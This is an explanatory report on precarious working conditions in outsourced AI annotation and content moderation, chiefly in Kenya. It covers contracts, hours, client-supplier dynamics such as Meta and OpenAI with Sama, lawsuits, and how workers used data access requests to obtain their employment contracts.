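# Short contracts, overtime and constant availability in outsourced AI data work: how the conditions are established and judged

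## What outsourced AI data work is and what makes it precarious

Data work is the human labour of preparing, labelling, checking or moderating the data that AI systems learn from and run on. Much of it is annotation, which means labelling images, text, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. An annotator might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street scene, or mark whether a sentence sounds angry. Content moderators review users' posts and decide whether they may stay up. AI developers and social media companies keep some of this work in-house and buy much of the rest from outsourcing firms. These firms, known in the trade as BPOs (short for business process outsourcing), employ workers to carry out part of a client company's operations. Workers and researchers have reported short contracts, long and partly unpaid hours, and shifts that follow the client's needs. The best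 documented cases are in Kenya.

Annotation and content moderation overlap in practice, though not everyone would group them together. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of AI Data Work*, use the term for the labour of preparing data and evaluating models, and a moderator who deletes a Facebook post appears to do neither. But moderators' decisions accumulate into datasets that train automatic detection systems, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, and the same firm may sell both services. Facebook engaged the outsourcing firm Sama to moderate content for sub-Saharan Africa in early 2019. Kenyan moderators later labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, also through Sama, according to Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Content Exposure*.

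### An annotator's shift and a moderator's shift

*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study with 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for the car industry, describes an annotator's ordinary day. It typically starts with a status check, in a meeting or by email. The team lead goes through the work returned from the previous evening's quality check, hands out the day's images and explains any change to the tool or the labels. The annotator reads the guideline and then labels images towards a daily target. Before the day ends, a quality analyst collects the files and looks for errors. The annotator corrects these first thing next morning, and the corrections do not count towards the new day's target.

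Team leads often set that target from past projects and the client's deadline. Another method is a trial in which a fast, a medium-speed and a slow annotator work through the same sample and their average becomes everyone's target, which puts slower workers behind from the start. Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most people could reach it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. The target was also the same for marking out everything in an image pixel by pixel as for drawing boxes, which is far quicker.

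The data go through three checks before reaching the client. Analysts, one for every four or five annotators, examine each label, a senior analyst checks random samples, and the project manager does a final review. By then the data are usually about 98% accurate. Some of the errors are hardly the annotator's fault. One client rejected a batch because the labels did not distinguish dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline did not include that distinction.

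Other annotators have no daily batch. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, distinguishes between workers who receive projects and workers who process queues of tasks. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two Indian annotation centres, describes nearly 100 annotators who processed a queue for the automated tills of cashierless shops, most of which were in rich countries. When the AI failed to identify a shopper or got a bill wrong, an annotator corrected it in near real time. The busiest shift ran from ten at night to seven in the morning, to match shopping hours in North America. Six tasks might arrive in one hour and twenty in the next, so an hourly target made no sense. Managers instead tracked average handling time, the mean time per task for each type of task and each person, and compared it with a baseline agreed with the client.

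Content moderators in Africa work eight to ten hours a day and must decide on every item, however graphic, without skipping, Abdelkadir and colleagues report. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes a moderator in Colombia who told the labour rights group Equidem that a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds would take only three hours and twenty minutes, less than half of an eight-hour shift. Perhaps the queue did not fill the shift, or one of the numbers is inaccurate. The quotation is still decent evidence of pressure to work fast, though a poor guide to how much work there was. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers in four countries, which makes it less likely that the pressure was unique to one moderator.

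Workers are judged on accuracy as well as speed. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) reports that they are commonly required to be 98% to 99% accurate and may have to work extra hours or be dismissed if they fall short. In Kenya, outsourcing firms typically score staff on tasks per hour, error rates, decision speed and idle time, according to the confidential testimonies in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*. A Colombian moderator in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* complained of penalties for missing a quality standard that changed every month.

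### How an outsourcing firm differs from a platform

Much of what people know about data work concerns crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which are online marketplaces where clients post small tasks and independent contractors in many countries complete them for a fee per task. Outsourcing firms, by contrast, employ their workers, supervise them, usually on the firm's premises, and pay them for their time. For some of these firms, data work is one service among others, such as customer service or accounting. Teleperformance, headquartered in Paris, does customer service as well as moderation for TikTok and Meta. Other firms sell only AI data services, and the usual example is Sama, based in San Francisco. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) examines contracts from both companies.

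A platform worker earns nothing when there are no tasks. An outsourcing firm, at least on paper, still has to pay its staff in a quiet hour, which gives it a motive to match staffing closely to the client's demand, through rosters that change weekly or contracts that end with the project. Payment by the task also continues in some deals between clients and firms. *Making Data Work Count* describes two kinds of deal, in which the client pays either for a volume of work, say 50,000 tasks a day, or for a number of full-time people. A firm that sells by volume and pays its annotators by the month earns more from every extra image they finish, which partly explains the rising targets.

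The two models overlap more than their definitions suggest. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish them by management, with human supervisors in outsourcing firms and algorithms on platforms, but the Kenyan testimonies describe outsourcing firms where software does much of the scoring. Some firms also let people work from home, and some hire freelancers for one project at a time. An investigator can therefore learn roughly what to expect from a company's label, but not whether a particular worker has a wage, a desk or a contract.

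### How large the sector is, and where

The most useful survey of the whole sector comes from Fairwork, a research project led from the Oxford Internet Institute that rates companies on working conditions. For *Who Powers AI?*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) searched business databases, marketplaces and company websites and found more than 750 candidates. They excluded inactive firms, platforms and firms that did not seem to offer data work by humans, which left 116, including some they already knew from fieldwork. About 65% were generalists, and 35% appeared to sell only AI data services. Annotation was the only data service at 60% of the firms and moderation at 13%, while 27% offered both. Half of the firms (57) date from the 2010s, and another 29 had already appeared in the 2020s.

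The owners and the workers are often in different places. Of the firms, 55% have their headquarters in the Global North, but 94% deliver at least some of their services from the Global South and 80% deliver all of them from there. Among firms that listed their locations, 46% had workers in India, 19% in the Philippines and 14% in Colombia. Most data work in outsourcing firms seems to happen in an office. Of the 72% of firms that gave any indication of this, 87% had people on site for at least part of the work.

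These are shares of firms, so a company with fifty annotators counts as much as one with fifty thousand. The researchers also couldn't tell which of a generalist firm's services were done in which country, so an office in Manila might do moderation or might only answer phones. Small local providers with little web presence are probably missing. The figures are good evidence that the industry delivers its services mostly from poorer countries, but they don't measure how many people do the work there.

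Pidoux and colleagues mapped the industry in Africa with members of the African Content Moderators Union and published the map with a worker questionnaire. They identified 17 firms, starting from companies where workers had been or still were employed and filling in the details from corporate websites. Ten of the firms currently have active operations on the continent, and together they cover 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Several of the others, including Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African workers remotely without a local office. Six of the 17 have their headquarters in Africa, so the industry is not run wholly from abroad, but the clients of the seven firms for which the researchers had client data are mostly North American and European.

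The map is based on its makers' knowledge, which is strongest for East and West Africa. Each country on it has at least one relevant firm, possibly with very few data workers. The makers know of no official count to check the map against, and misleading job titles would make one hard to produce. Union members told the researchers that firms sometimes describe the whole operation as call centre services, and that contracts may use the title "customer service representative" for someone who annotates data, moderates content and answers customers.

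### The parts of precarity

Precarity means insecurity of job, hours and income, and little power to contest it. Precarity is too broad to measure as a whole, so it helps to split it into six parts: contract length, hours, availability, pay, strain and the power to object.

A *fixed-term contract* ends on a set date unless the employer renews it. *Rolling contracts* are a series of short fixed-term contracts with the same employer. Between contracts, workers may be on the *bench*, waiting unpaid without knowing whether the firm will call them back. *Unpaid overtime* is time that the employer requires beyond the contracted hours and does not pay for. An *availability demand* is a requirement to be ready for work at times the employer chooses, whether or not any work comes. Hours and availability need to be measured separately because a person can face heavy availability demands but work few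 hours.

Pay can be judged against the legal minimum or against a *living wage*, an estimate of the pay that covers a basic but decent life for a worker and dependants in a given place. *Job strain* is the combination of high demands and little control over how to meet them. Work with harmless pictures of road signs can cause it, as can work with violent video. Workers' power to object depends partly on whether they are allowed to speak, and a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) forbids them to reveal information that the employer calls confidential. Workers can seek information through a *subject access request*, a formal demand under data protection law for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them.

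Any one of these problems can exist without the others, as *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) shows through fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019. The company in Buenos Aires gave its roughly 200 data workers a steady salary and benefits, which is unusual in the trade. But it paid the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, well below the poverty line, in a year of more than 50% inflation, and workers disliked the fixed shifts. The company in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers who chose their own hours and earned a fee per picture. Most of those interviewed were content with the pay and flexibility, but many wanted steadier work and income.

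Alyanak and colleagues scored Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones, on separate criteria. It earned both available points for pay, having raised its minimum rate in March 2025 to five euros an hour, above the living wage in every country where it operates. It earned no point for secure employment, because annotators are freelancers who work from project to project. The company's first audit of what workers received found that bank charges, currency conversion and other deductions could take up to 40% of expected earnings in some places. The company then capped deductions by its partner organisations at 10%.

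Annotators with steady jobs can still lack overtime pay and fixed days off. In *Whose AI Dream?*, 14 of the 25 annotators were in full-time employment when interviewed, but all 25 said their companies did not pay for extra hours. The annotators behind the cashierless tills were also employed, but their six days off a month could fall on any day of the week, and their managers redrew the roster each week from the client's figures.

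Psychological distress can differ greatly among people in the same occupation. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 African moderators, who averaged 21.9 on a standard distress questionnaire, where higher is worse. In an earlier survey of 160 moderators on other continents, the average was 10.7. Some of that gap may reflect who answered, since 83 of the 134 had already left the work and former moderators tended to score worse than current ones.

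These conditions affect one another, probably most through contract renewal. According to AlgorithmWatch, outsourcing firms in Kenya use workers' performance scores to decide on shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. A moderator whose contract ends next month therefore has more to lose by refusing an extra hour, or asking to be paid for it, than a permanent colleague with the same target and queue.

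## Finding out who sets the terms: the client, the outsourcing firm and the worker

A worker who wants a longer contract or a fixed day off will usually ask the outsourcing firm, which signed the worker's contract. The firm may have little freedom to agree, because its own agreement with the client sets how much work there is, how quickly the firm must deliver it and what the firm earns. An investigation of working conditions therefore has to begin with the client's agreement with the firm.

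### From the client's order to the worker's contract

An order for data work normally sets how long the project lasts and how much notice the client must give to end it early. The notice period often matters more than the length. If the client can leave a two-year project at 30 days' notice, the firm can count on only one month's income at any time, so it is wary of promising its workers more than a month's pay.

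The order also sets a price, either per hour or per item. The client bears the cost of slow work under an hourly price, and the firm bears it under a per-item price. With per-item pricing, the firm also pays for mistakes, because it has to label a rejected image again for no extra money. It can pass that cost on to workers by not counting corrections toward their daily targets, as the annotators interviewed in India described. For workers, the order's accuracy and turnaround requirements mean quality scores, rosters and late finishes.

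An example with invented numbers shows why a firm worries about idle staff. Suppose it employs 100 annotators for 160 hours a month each and the client pays $7 an hour. Each hour costs the firm $3 in wages and $3 for the office, supervisors and quality checks. The firm takes in $112,000 a month, spends $96,000 and keeps $16,000. If the client cuts its order by a quarter and the firm keeps everyone, income falls to $84,000 and the firm loses $12,000 a month. If it can drop 25 annotators immediately while its other costs stay the same, it breaks even.

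A larger order creates pressure for longer hours instead. To deliver a quarter more work, the same firm could hire 25 people it might not need next month, or have its existing staff work ten more hours a week. If it doesn't pay for those hours, it saves $12,000 a month in wages.

The firm could try to pass the risk back to the client by asking for longer notice or a guaranteed minimum of work. The more it depends on that client, the less likely it is to succeed. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14% and 48% of a data-work supplier's revenue. The big technology companies spread their orders over many suppliers and can move work between them. In 2024, Google ended its contract with the Australian firm Appen, which was getting about 30% of its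 revenue from Google. A year earlier, workers on the project in the United States had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would give the work to new suppliers. This doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the rise, but other suppliers could easily conclude that it did.

Workers are in an even weaker position, and the best evidence for this is a randomised trial in Nairobi. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) recounts how the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young applicants for a training course at Sama. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group. Those who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years. The gain came from the job, and equivalent jobs were evidently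 hard to find, so applicants had good reason to accept whatever contract came with it.

The trial also suggests that Sama was not simply a bad employer. Pay at its delivery centre was about $301 a month, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage, and workers stayed 25 months on average in 2020. People can be better off with an insecure job than without it. But the trial took place while Sama was hiring for a large client contract, as Vota points out, so it could not measure what happens to workers when such a contract ends.

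The arrangement is rather strange in terms of efficiency, because a company the size of Google can absorb a bad month in its labelling budget far more easily than an annotator can absorb a month without wages. The annotator probably ends up with the risk because, of the three parties, they are the least able to refuse it.

### What OpenAI paid Sama

Prices in this trade are normally confidential. The best known exception is Sama's work for OpenAI, which ended in 2022. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. According to TIME, the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, which is 11% to 16% of that price. Sama put the possible range higher, at $1.46 to $3.74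 after tax, or 12% to 30%.

The workers' figure is after tax, and Sama said that the $12.50 also paid for infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference between the two figures can't be treated as Sama's profit. To calculate the margin, an investigator would need the full cost of employing everyone on the project and the number of hours Sama billed. The comparison does show that wages were a small part of the price. If OpenAI had paid one dollar more per hour and Sama had passed all of it on, the lowest-paid workers' take-home pay could have risen by well over half, even after some tax.

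Accounts of the workload also differed. Workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama chose to end the work early, in February 2022. Vota notes that most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paying projects and others lost their jobs.

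### How Meta's contract with Sama ended

Meta was a much bigger client. It first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, a job that occupied around 1,500 employees, according to *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). Meta also hired Sama for content moderation in 2019. In January 2023 Sama gave up moderation and cut about 200 jobs, but it continued to label data for Meta.

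In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, some of which showed people having sex, undressing or using the toilet. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers published the story, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. On 16 April, Sama announced plans to make 1,108 people in Nairobi redundant.

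Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", a claim Sama rejected. "Standards" could mean privacy, quality or the treatment of workers. *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) reports that Sama's country lead said "client programmes evolve" and described this as standard in the industry. Sama had tried and failed to keep the contract. The timing makes it plausible that Meta was reacting to the disclosures, but Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, reported at the time that neither company had said whether the glasses project was the one that ended.

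Press accounts also differ on what the workers were doing. Kamau (2026), in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, describes Sama as Meta's moderation contractor, and Nzomo mentions both moderation and annotation. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) says the remaining business was services such as data labelling. AP's account is probably right, because Sama had withdrawn from moderation three years earlier.

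Kamau reported that Sama planned to dismiss the workers at the end of April, about two weeks after the announcement. Radio Generation's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract* (2026) reported that the dismissals would come before the contract with Meta had formally ended. Kenya's Employment Act requires a month's notice of redundancy or a month's wages instead, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. A worker earning $301 a month would get roughly $300 in severance after two full years at Sama and none after eleven months. Sama did not disclose what it offered beyond that minimum. These rules apply only when the firm cuts employment short. An employer generally owes no severance when a fixed-term contract runs out, which makes such contracts even more attractive to a firm that might lose its client.

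*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. Sama blamed lawsuits, but it had also lost Meta, its largest client, seven months earlier, and it is hard to judge which did more damage without seeing its accounts. Either way, workers who win claims against Sama may find that it has no money left to pay them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, is now calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

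### Whether weak law or poor management explains more

Clients change suppliers in every industry, and weak Kenyan law or bad management at Sama may have made the consequences worse for Kenyan workers. But weak law is probably not the main cause, because workers in countries with stronger protection also often lose their jobs when a client leaves. The Canadian firm Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In the United States, Scale AI lost Google, the source of about 20% of its revenue, after Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. A month later, Scale AI said it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors, Silva reports. Scale AI denies that any evidence links Meta's investment to its freelance workers' earnings.

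Law made more difference to how the Barcelona workers left. The main Spanish unions negotiated the redundancy package, and a smaller union has asked a court to cancel the dismissals. Kenyan law is not obviously weak on paper either. In 2023 a court ordered Sama to keep paying its moderators and halt redundancies while their case continued, and in July 2026 *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reported a ruling that made layoffs harder for employers to justify. The greater weakness seems to be delay, as a moderator who sued in May 2022 was still waiting for a trial in early 2026.

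Immigration status can keep workers from using even good laws. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations gave Teleperformance formal notice over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary. *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that they accuse the subsidiary, among other things, of recruiting foreigners for their languages and leaving many without proper papers. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who heads the Oversight Lab, says these workers don't dare complain because the company could use their status against them. Teleperformance did not answer the journalists' questions. If mediation does not begin within three months, the groups may sue in France.

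Managers' decisions also affect working conditions, as with the salaried jobs in Buenos Aires and the pay rise at Humans in the Loop. Offering steady work is harder than raising pay, because someone has to fund the months without orders.

On this evidence, the client's power to leave best explains why the jobs end, while law and management explain much of what workers get before and after. The cases overrepresent layoffs, since journalists report the dramatic ones and rarely write about contracts that a client quietly renews. The explanations are also connected, because clients can move work between countries, which gives governments that want the jobs a reason to keep the law convenient for clients. In the opinion piece *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side for that reason.

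### Who counts as the employer in law

If the client sets many of the terms, workers may want to hold it responsible for them. In Kenya, Meta has argued that Sama, not Meta, employed the moderators. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Sama had dismissed him after he tried to organise a union in 2019, and told him that his actions put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Its statement about Facebook still suggests that a client can influence discipline without giving any instruction.

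Motaung's lawyers argue that Sama was Meta's agent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and worked closely with its employees. It also says Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement during working hours. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case. The judge relied partly on the money Meta earns from Kenyan users, according to Toussaint Nothias of New York University, who reviewed the litigation in March 2026.

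A second case followed in March 2023, when 183 moderators challenged their dismissal after Sama withdrew from moderation. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama staff. Here a judge went further and held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did the work on Meta's software. In June 2023 the court issued interim orders for Sama to keep paying the moderators and for them to receive psychiatric and other care. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

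In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases, which allowed the cases to proceed towards trial. The judges decided only that Kenyan courts may hear the claims, not whether Meta owes the workers anything. The finding that Meta was the true employer came at an early stage, and the trial court could still disagree. In Motaung's case the court postponed another ruling in February 2026. AP described the moderators' case as ongoing that April. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a further suit by 30 people against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company.

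Basic facts about these cases need checking against the court files. AP reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, while Nothias gives the figure of 1.6 billion for a restitution fund in another lawsuit, about Facebook posts during Ethiopia's civil war. The case names also get mixed up. The moderators' case is *Arendse and 182 others v Meta Platforms*, petition E052 of 2023, and searching by that number avoids the confusion.

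Parliament could change the law whatever the judges decide. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, introduced in Kenya's Senate, would make outsourcing firms alone answerable for their workers' employment claims and so protect clients such as Meta. The existing cases were all still open when Nothias reviewed them. The bill's current stage is best checked in the Senate's own records, because it is easy to confuse with a separate Business Laws (Amendment) Act 2024, which deals with matters such as banks' capital.

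### How to trace a hidden client

Many workers don't know who the client is. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation companies they used. Silva pieced the connections together from press reports, union statements and the companies' own publications, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 suppliers between them. Amazon appeared to have 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, so a firm that isn't on it may still supply one of these companies.

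A worker's papers can fill some of the gaps, though the job title is often the least helpful detail in them. Motaung's court filings describe advertisements for "call centre agents" that did not mention Facebook or disturbing material. It is more useful to ask what was on the screen, what the worker had to decide and whose rules applied.

The payslip and contract should give the employer's full legal name, which may differ from the name on the building. Sama was formerly called Samasource, and it appears in Kenyan court cases as Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. In Barcelona, Telus traded as CCC Barcelona Digital Services. Majorel became part of Teleperformance in 2023, so a moderator may appear to have worked for two firms while staying in the same job. An investigator should search for every name the firm has used and record the dates, because a supplier's clients in 2022 may not be its clients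 in 2026. The legal name also matters when a firm collapses, since a parent company and its Kenyan subsidiary can have separate debts.

The tools workers use are usually stronger clues to who the client is. Meta's moderators worked in Meta's systems. Microsoft hosts a platform called the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects to suppliers including Appen and Clickworker, so a worker who logs in there has a fairly direct link to Microsoft. Web addresses, login pages, training manuals and the names of people on client calls can also help identify the client. Non-disclosure agreements may cover this material, so workers should get legal advice before copying it.

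Company documents provide a separate check on who the client is. Suppliers listed on a stock exchange have to warn investors about their dependence on large customers, and Appen and Telus have both discussed that risk publicly. Cloud marketplace listings are weaker evidence. Amazon's marketplace recommends the annotation firms Cogito and iMerit to its customers, which shows that Amazon has screened them, mainly for security, but not that it bought the work a particular worker is doing. Some links remain contested, and Scale AI would not confirm to SOMO that it worked for Amazon. A login page and a company filing that point to the same client in the same months are much harder to dismiss and are enough to justify writing to that client with specific questions about price, notice and deadlines.

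## Obtaining the employment contract and reading its clauses

A worker who wants paid overtime or a fixed roster needs to know what the employment contract provides, whatever the client and the outsourcing firm have agreed. Many data workers have no copy. In the survey that Pidoux and colleagues ran with the African Content Moderators Union, 7 of the 63 people who answered a question about contract length had no contract. Others signed a contract or an NDA but never received a copy from the firm.

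Researchers also have trouble getting contracts, because they can't force a company to show them. Sama let Fairwork examine its contracts in 2023, but a company that cooperates voluntarily can choose what to hand over. Workers who have copies of their own contracts can pass them on, but many fear the consequences. Of the 63 people who answered the survey's question about problems at work, 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

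A Kenyan worker without a copy of the contract can still go to court. Under Kenya's Employment Act, an employer who can't produce the written terms has to prove or disprove the terms the worker alleges. But few workers sue, and a union or a journalist needs the document itself. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues) describes how five former moderators and customer service workers used European data protection law to try to get their contracts. All five were leading members of the moderators' union and co-authors of the study. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit that helps people exercise their data rights, supported them.

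### How European law can reach an employer in Nairobi

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to make a subject access request. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, which on a natural reading includes a contract with the worker's name on it. France's highest court for employment disputes has treated employment records as personal data, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. A second right, data portability, covers data that the person provided, which the organisation must return in a format a computer can read.

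The law applies to an organisation with an establishment in the EU when it processes data in the course of that establishment's activities, even if the processing happens outside the EU. The worker's nationality and country of residence make no difference. The workers argued that Teleperformance's Paris headquarters and Sama's office in the Netherlands were enough for the law to apply.

Teleperformance disagreed, telling one worker that a Kenyan subsidiary had processed a Kenyan citizen's data in Kenya, so Kenyan law applied "and not the GDPR". This argument has some merit, because the study treats any flow of personal data into or out of the EU as enough for the GDPR to apply, a broader test than the regulation's own. The workers' case against Teleperformance is still fairly good. The company answered one of them with a "Global Retention Policy" and ran requests through a central privacy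 office, which suggests that people outside Kenya help decide what happens to Kenyan staff records. The connection between Sama's Dutch office and a moderator's file in Nairobi is less obvious.

Both companies eventually handed over some data. Tighanimine and colleagues take this as evidence that invoking the GDPR worked, but Kenya's own Data Protection Act of 2019 adopts many of the same principles. The form that Sama made its former workers fill in has the same heading as the standard access form in Kenya's regulations, so Sama may have been complying with Kenyan law. A worker doesn't need to know which law prompted the disclosures before writing, since one letter can cite both.

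### Making the request

The five workers and their supporters went through six steps:

1. They searched the former employer's website for its privacy policy, its data protection officer and its procedure for requests.
2. They recorded each stage of the process and turned the record into tutorials for other workers.
3. Each worker listed the data they knew the company had collected during their daily work.
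4. The non-profit's data protection officer helped them draft the requests. They began by asking only whether the company held data about them, and once it had confirmed this they asked for specific categories.
5. When the company withheld something, they sent up to three follow-ups, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights.
6. Each worker went through the returned files with a sociologist and chose which to share. The sociologist removed identifying details and put the clauses into tables, which the group compared with their own experience.

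The third step is easy to skip, but it helps the worker check the reply. Someone who remembers clocking in every morning knows that attendance records existed and can ask where they are.

Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond to a data request. It can take two more months for a complex request if it explains the delay within the first month. *Recommendations to ensure the exercise of data access and portability rights* (Pidoux, Lamrini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sama took 36 days in both of its cases. Teleperformance took up to 53 days to send any data after checking a worker's identity, and one worker waited 65 days for additional data. A Teleperformance spokesperson said the company had contacted the workers within 14 days, according to Rest of World's *Kenya* (2025). Both accounts can be true, because the company may have contacted the workers before it sent their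 data.

Some of the obstacles look like ordinary bad administration. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link to a request form. Its online form did not let workers request access and portability together, and it replied from an address that could not receive mail. Two workers had to send a copy of their national ID, while the third had to supply details such as the project's name and a former manager's name within seven days or the company would close the case. Sama accepted requests by email but then made both workers submit them again on its own form. Intended or not, these obstacles could easily have made a worker without a lawyer or a union give up.

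Workers at the same company sent the same request but did not receive the same documents.

| Worker | Employer | Employment terms received | NDA received | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | No | Data collection form, retention policy |
| W2 | Teleperformance | None | No | Data collection form, retention policy |
| W3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | No | Data collection form |
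| W4 | Sama | Contract, extension and offer letters | Yes, but complete only after a second request | Work permits, background checks, some payslips |
| W5 | Sama | Contract and extension | Yes | Work permits, training records, some payslips |

Teleperformance also sent all three of its former workers a link to a payslip portal. Two of their logins no longer worked, and the third worker could log in but not download anything. The follow-up requests produced more data only for W4, whose NDA had arrived without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17. This may have been a scanning mistake, but the missing page included the clauses on how long the agreement lasts and when the company can go to court, so the follow-up was worth sending.

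A refusal can also be informative if the company lists what it holds. Teleperformance said that Kenyan law required it to keep employment data for five years after a worker left. Someone who left in January 2022 should therefore ask before January 2027. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Teleperformance deleted attendance records and performance reviews after 12 or 20 months. But in its fuller reply, which the policy report by Pidoux and colleagues reproduces, the company said that it deletes camera footage, access logs and browsing history after 12 months but keeps attendance records in encrypted form after 20. The difference matters to anyone trying to prove unpaid hours, because a company can still retrieve an encrypted record.

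Workers can send a request to the client as well. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, told Rest of World that Sama had not disclosed sharing her data with Meta. When she asked Facebook, the reply indicated that Sama had shared data about her with the company. Such a reply can help establish who the client was when the contract doesn't name it.

### Job title and duties

W1's appointment letter called the job "Swahili customer service representative grade A", and W3's contract used a similar title. Neither document explained the grade. W1's title was misleading, because W1 moderated content and trained new staff. W1 had been told when hired that the job would only involve translation. W3's title was incomplete, because W3 took customer calls for companies such as the online retailer Zalando but also moderated content. At Sama, the words "Content Moderator" appeared in the offer letter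 and the contract extension, but not in the main contract.

The duties were just as hard to determine. Teleperformance's contracts referred to an attached job description, which the company did not send, and allowed the company to alter duties "at the discretion of management". Sama's contracts listed no tasks. W5 received a separate "scope of work", which described moderation in the language of customer service. It asked the worker to "assist our community" and mentioned "reports of potentially abusive content", but did not warn about graphic material.

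With wording like this, a firm can hire someone to answer customers and later assign them to violent videos without offering a new contract or more pay. Most employers keep some freedom to change duties, and workers often don't mind, for example when an annotator switches from labelling road signs to parked cars. The clause becomes abusive when the firm uses it to hide the real job until the worker can no longer easily refuse it. To show that a firm did this, an investigator needs the job advertisement, the recruiter's messages, any separate warning the worker signed and the date on which the worker first saw graphic material.

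A 2026 openDemocracy investigation, republished by the magazine ZAM, found letters documenting a change of job for at least one worker. Teleperformance had offered the worker a job as a customer service representative in Nairobi, and a later letter announced a "transfer" to content moderation. The worker reported being pressured into the transfer and feeling unable to quit because another job would be hard to find. Teleperformance denied using fake jobs to recruit moderators and said it briefed candidates clearly at every stage. The letters show that the job changed, but not what the recruiter intended when making the original offer.

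### Hours, contract length and place of work

Teleperformance's contracts set a week of 45 to 48 hours, on shifts that supervisors assigned, and added that "additional hours may be required based on business requirements". Sama's contracts set a 45-hour week. They also required employees to give their full attention to the job during business hours and "at such other times as may be necessary", without extra pay.

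Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that both Sama and Teleperformance could demand extra hours without pay. This is clear for Sama, but the sentences they quote from Teleperformance's contracts give managers control over the hours and leave open whether the company pays for extra ones. A company might also treat its workers better or worse than its contracts suggest. Only attendance records and payslips for the same weeks can show whether people worked unpaid hours.

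The contracts differed more in length. W3's lasted three months. W1's appointment was for a year and "may or may not be renewed based on business needs/performance", so Teleperformance could let the job lapse without dismissing W1. Either worker could lose the job at 15 days' notice during probation, which lasted six months for W1 and one month for W3. Six months is long for a one-year job, but Kenyan law allows it and requires only seven days' notice.

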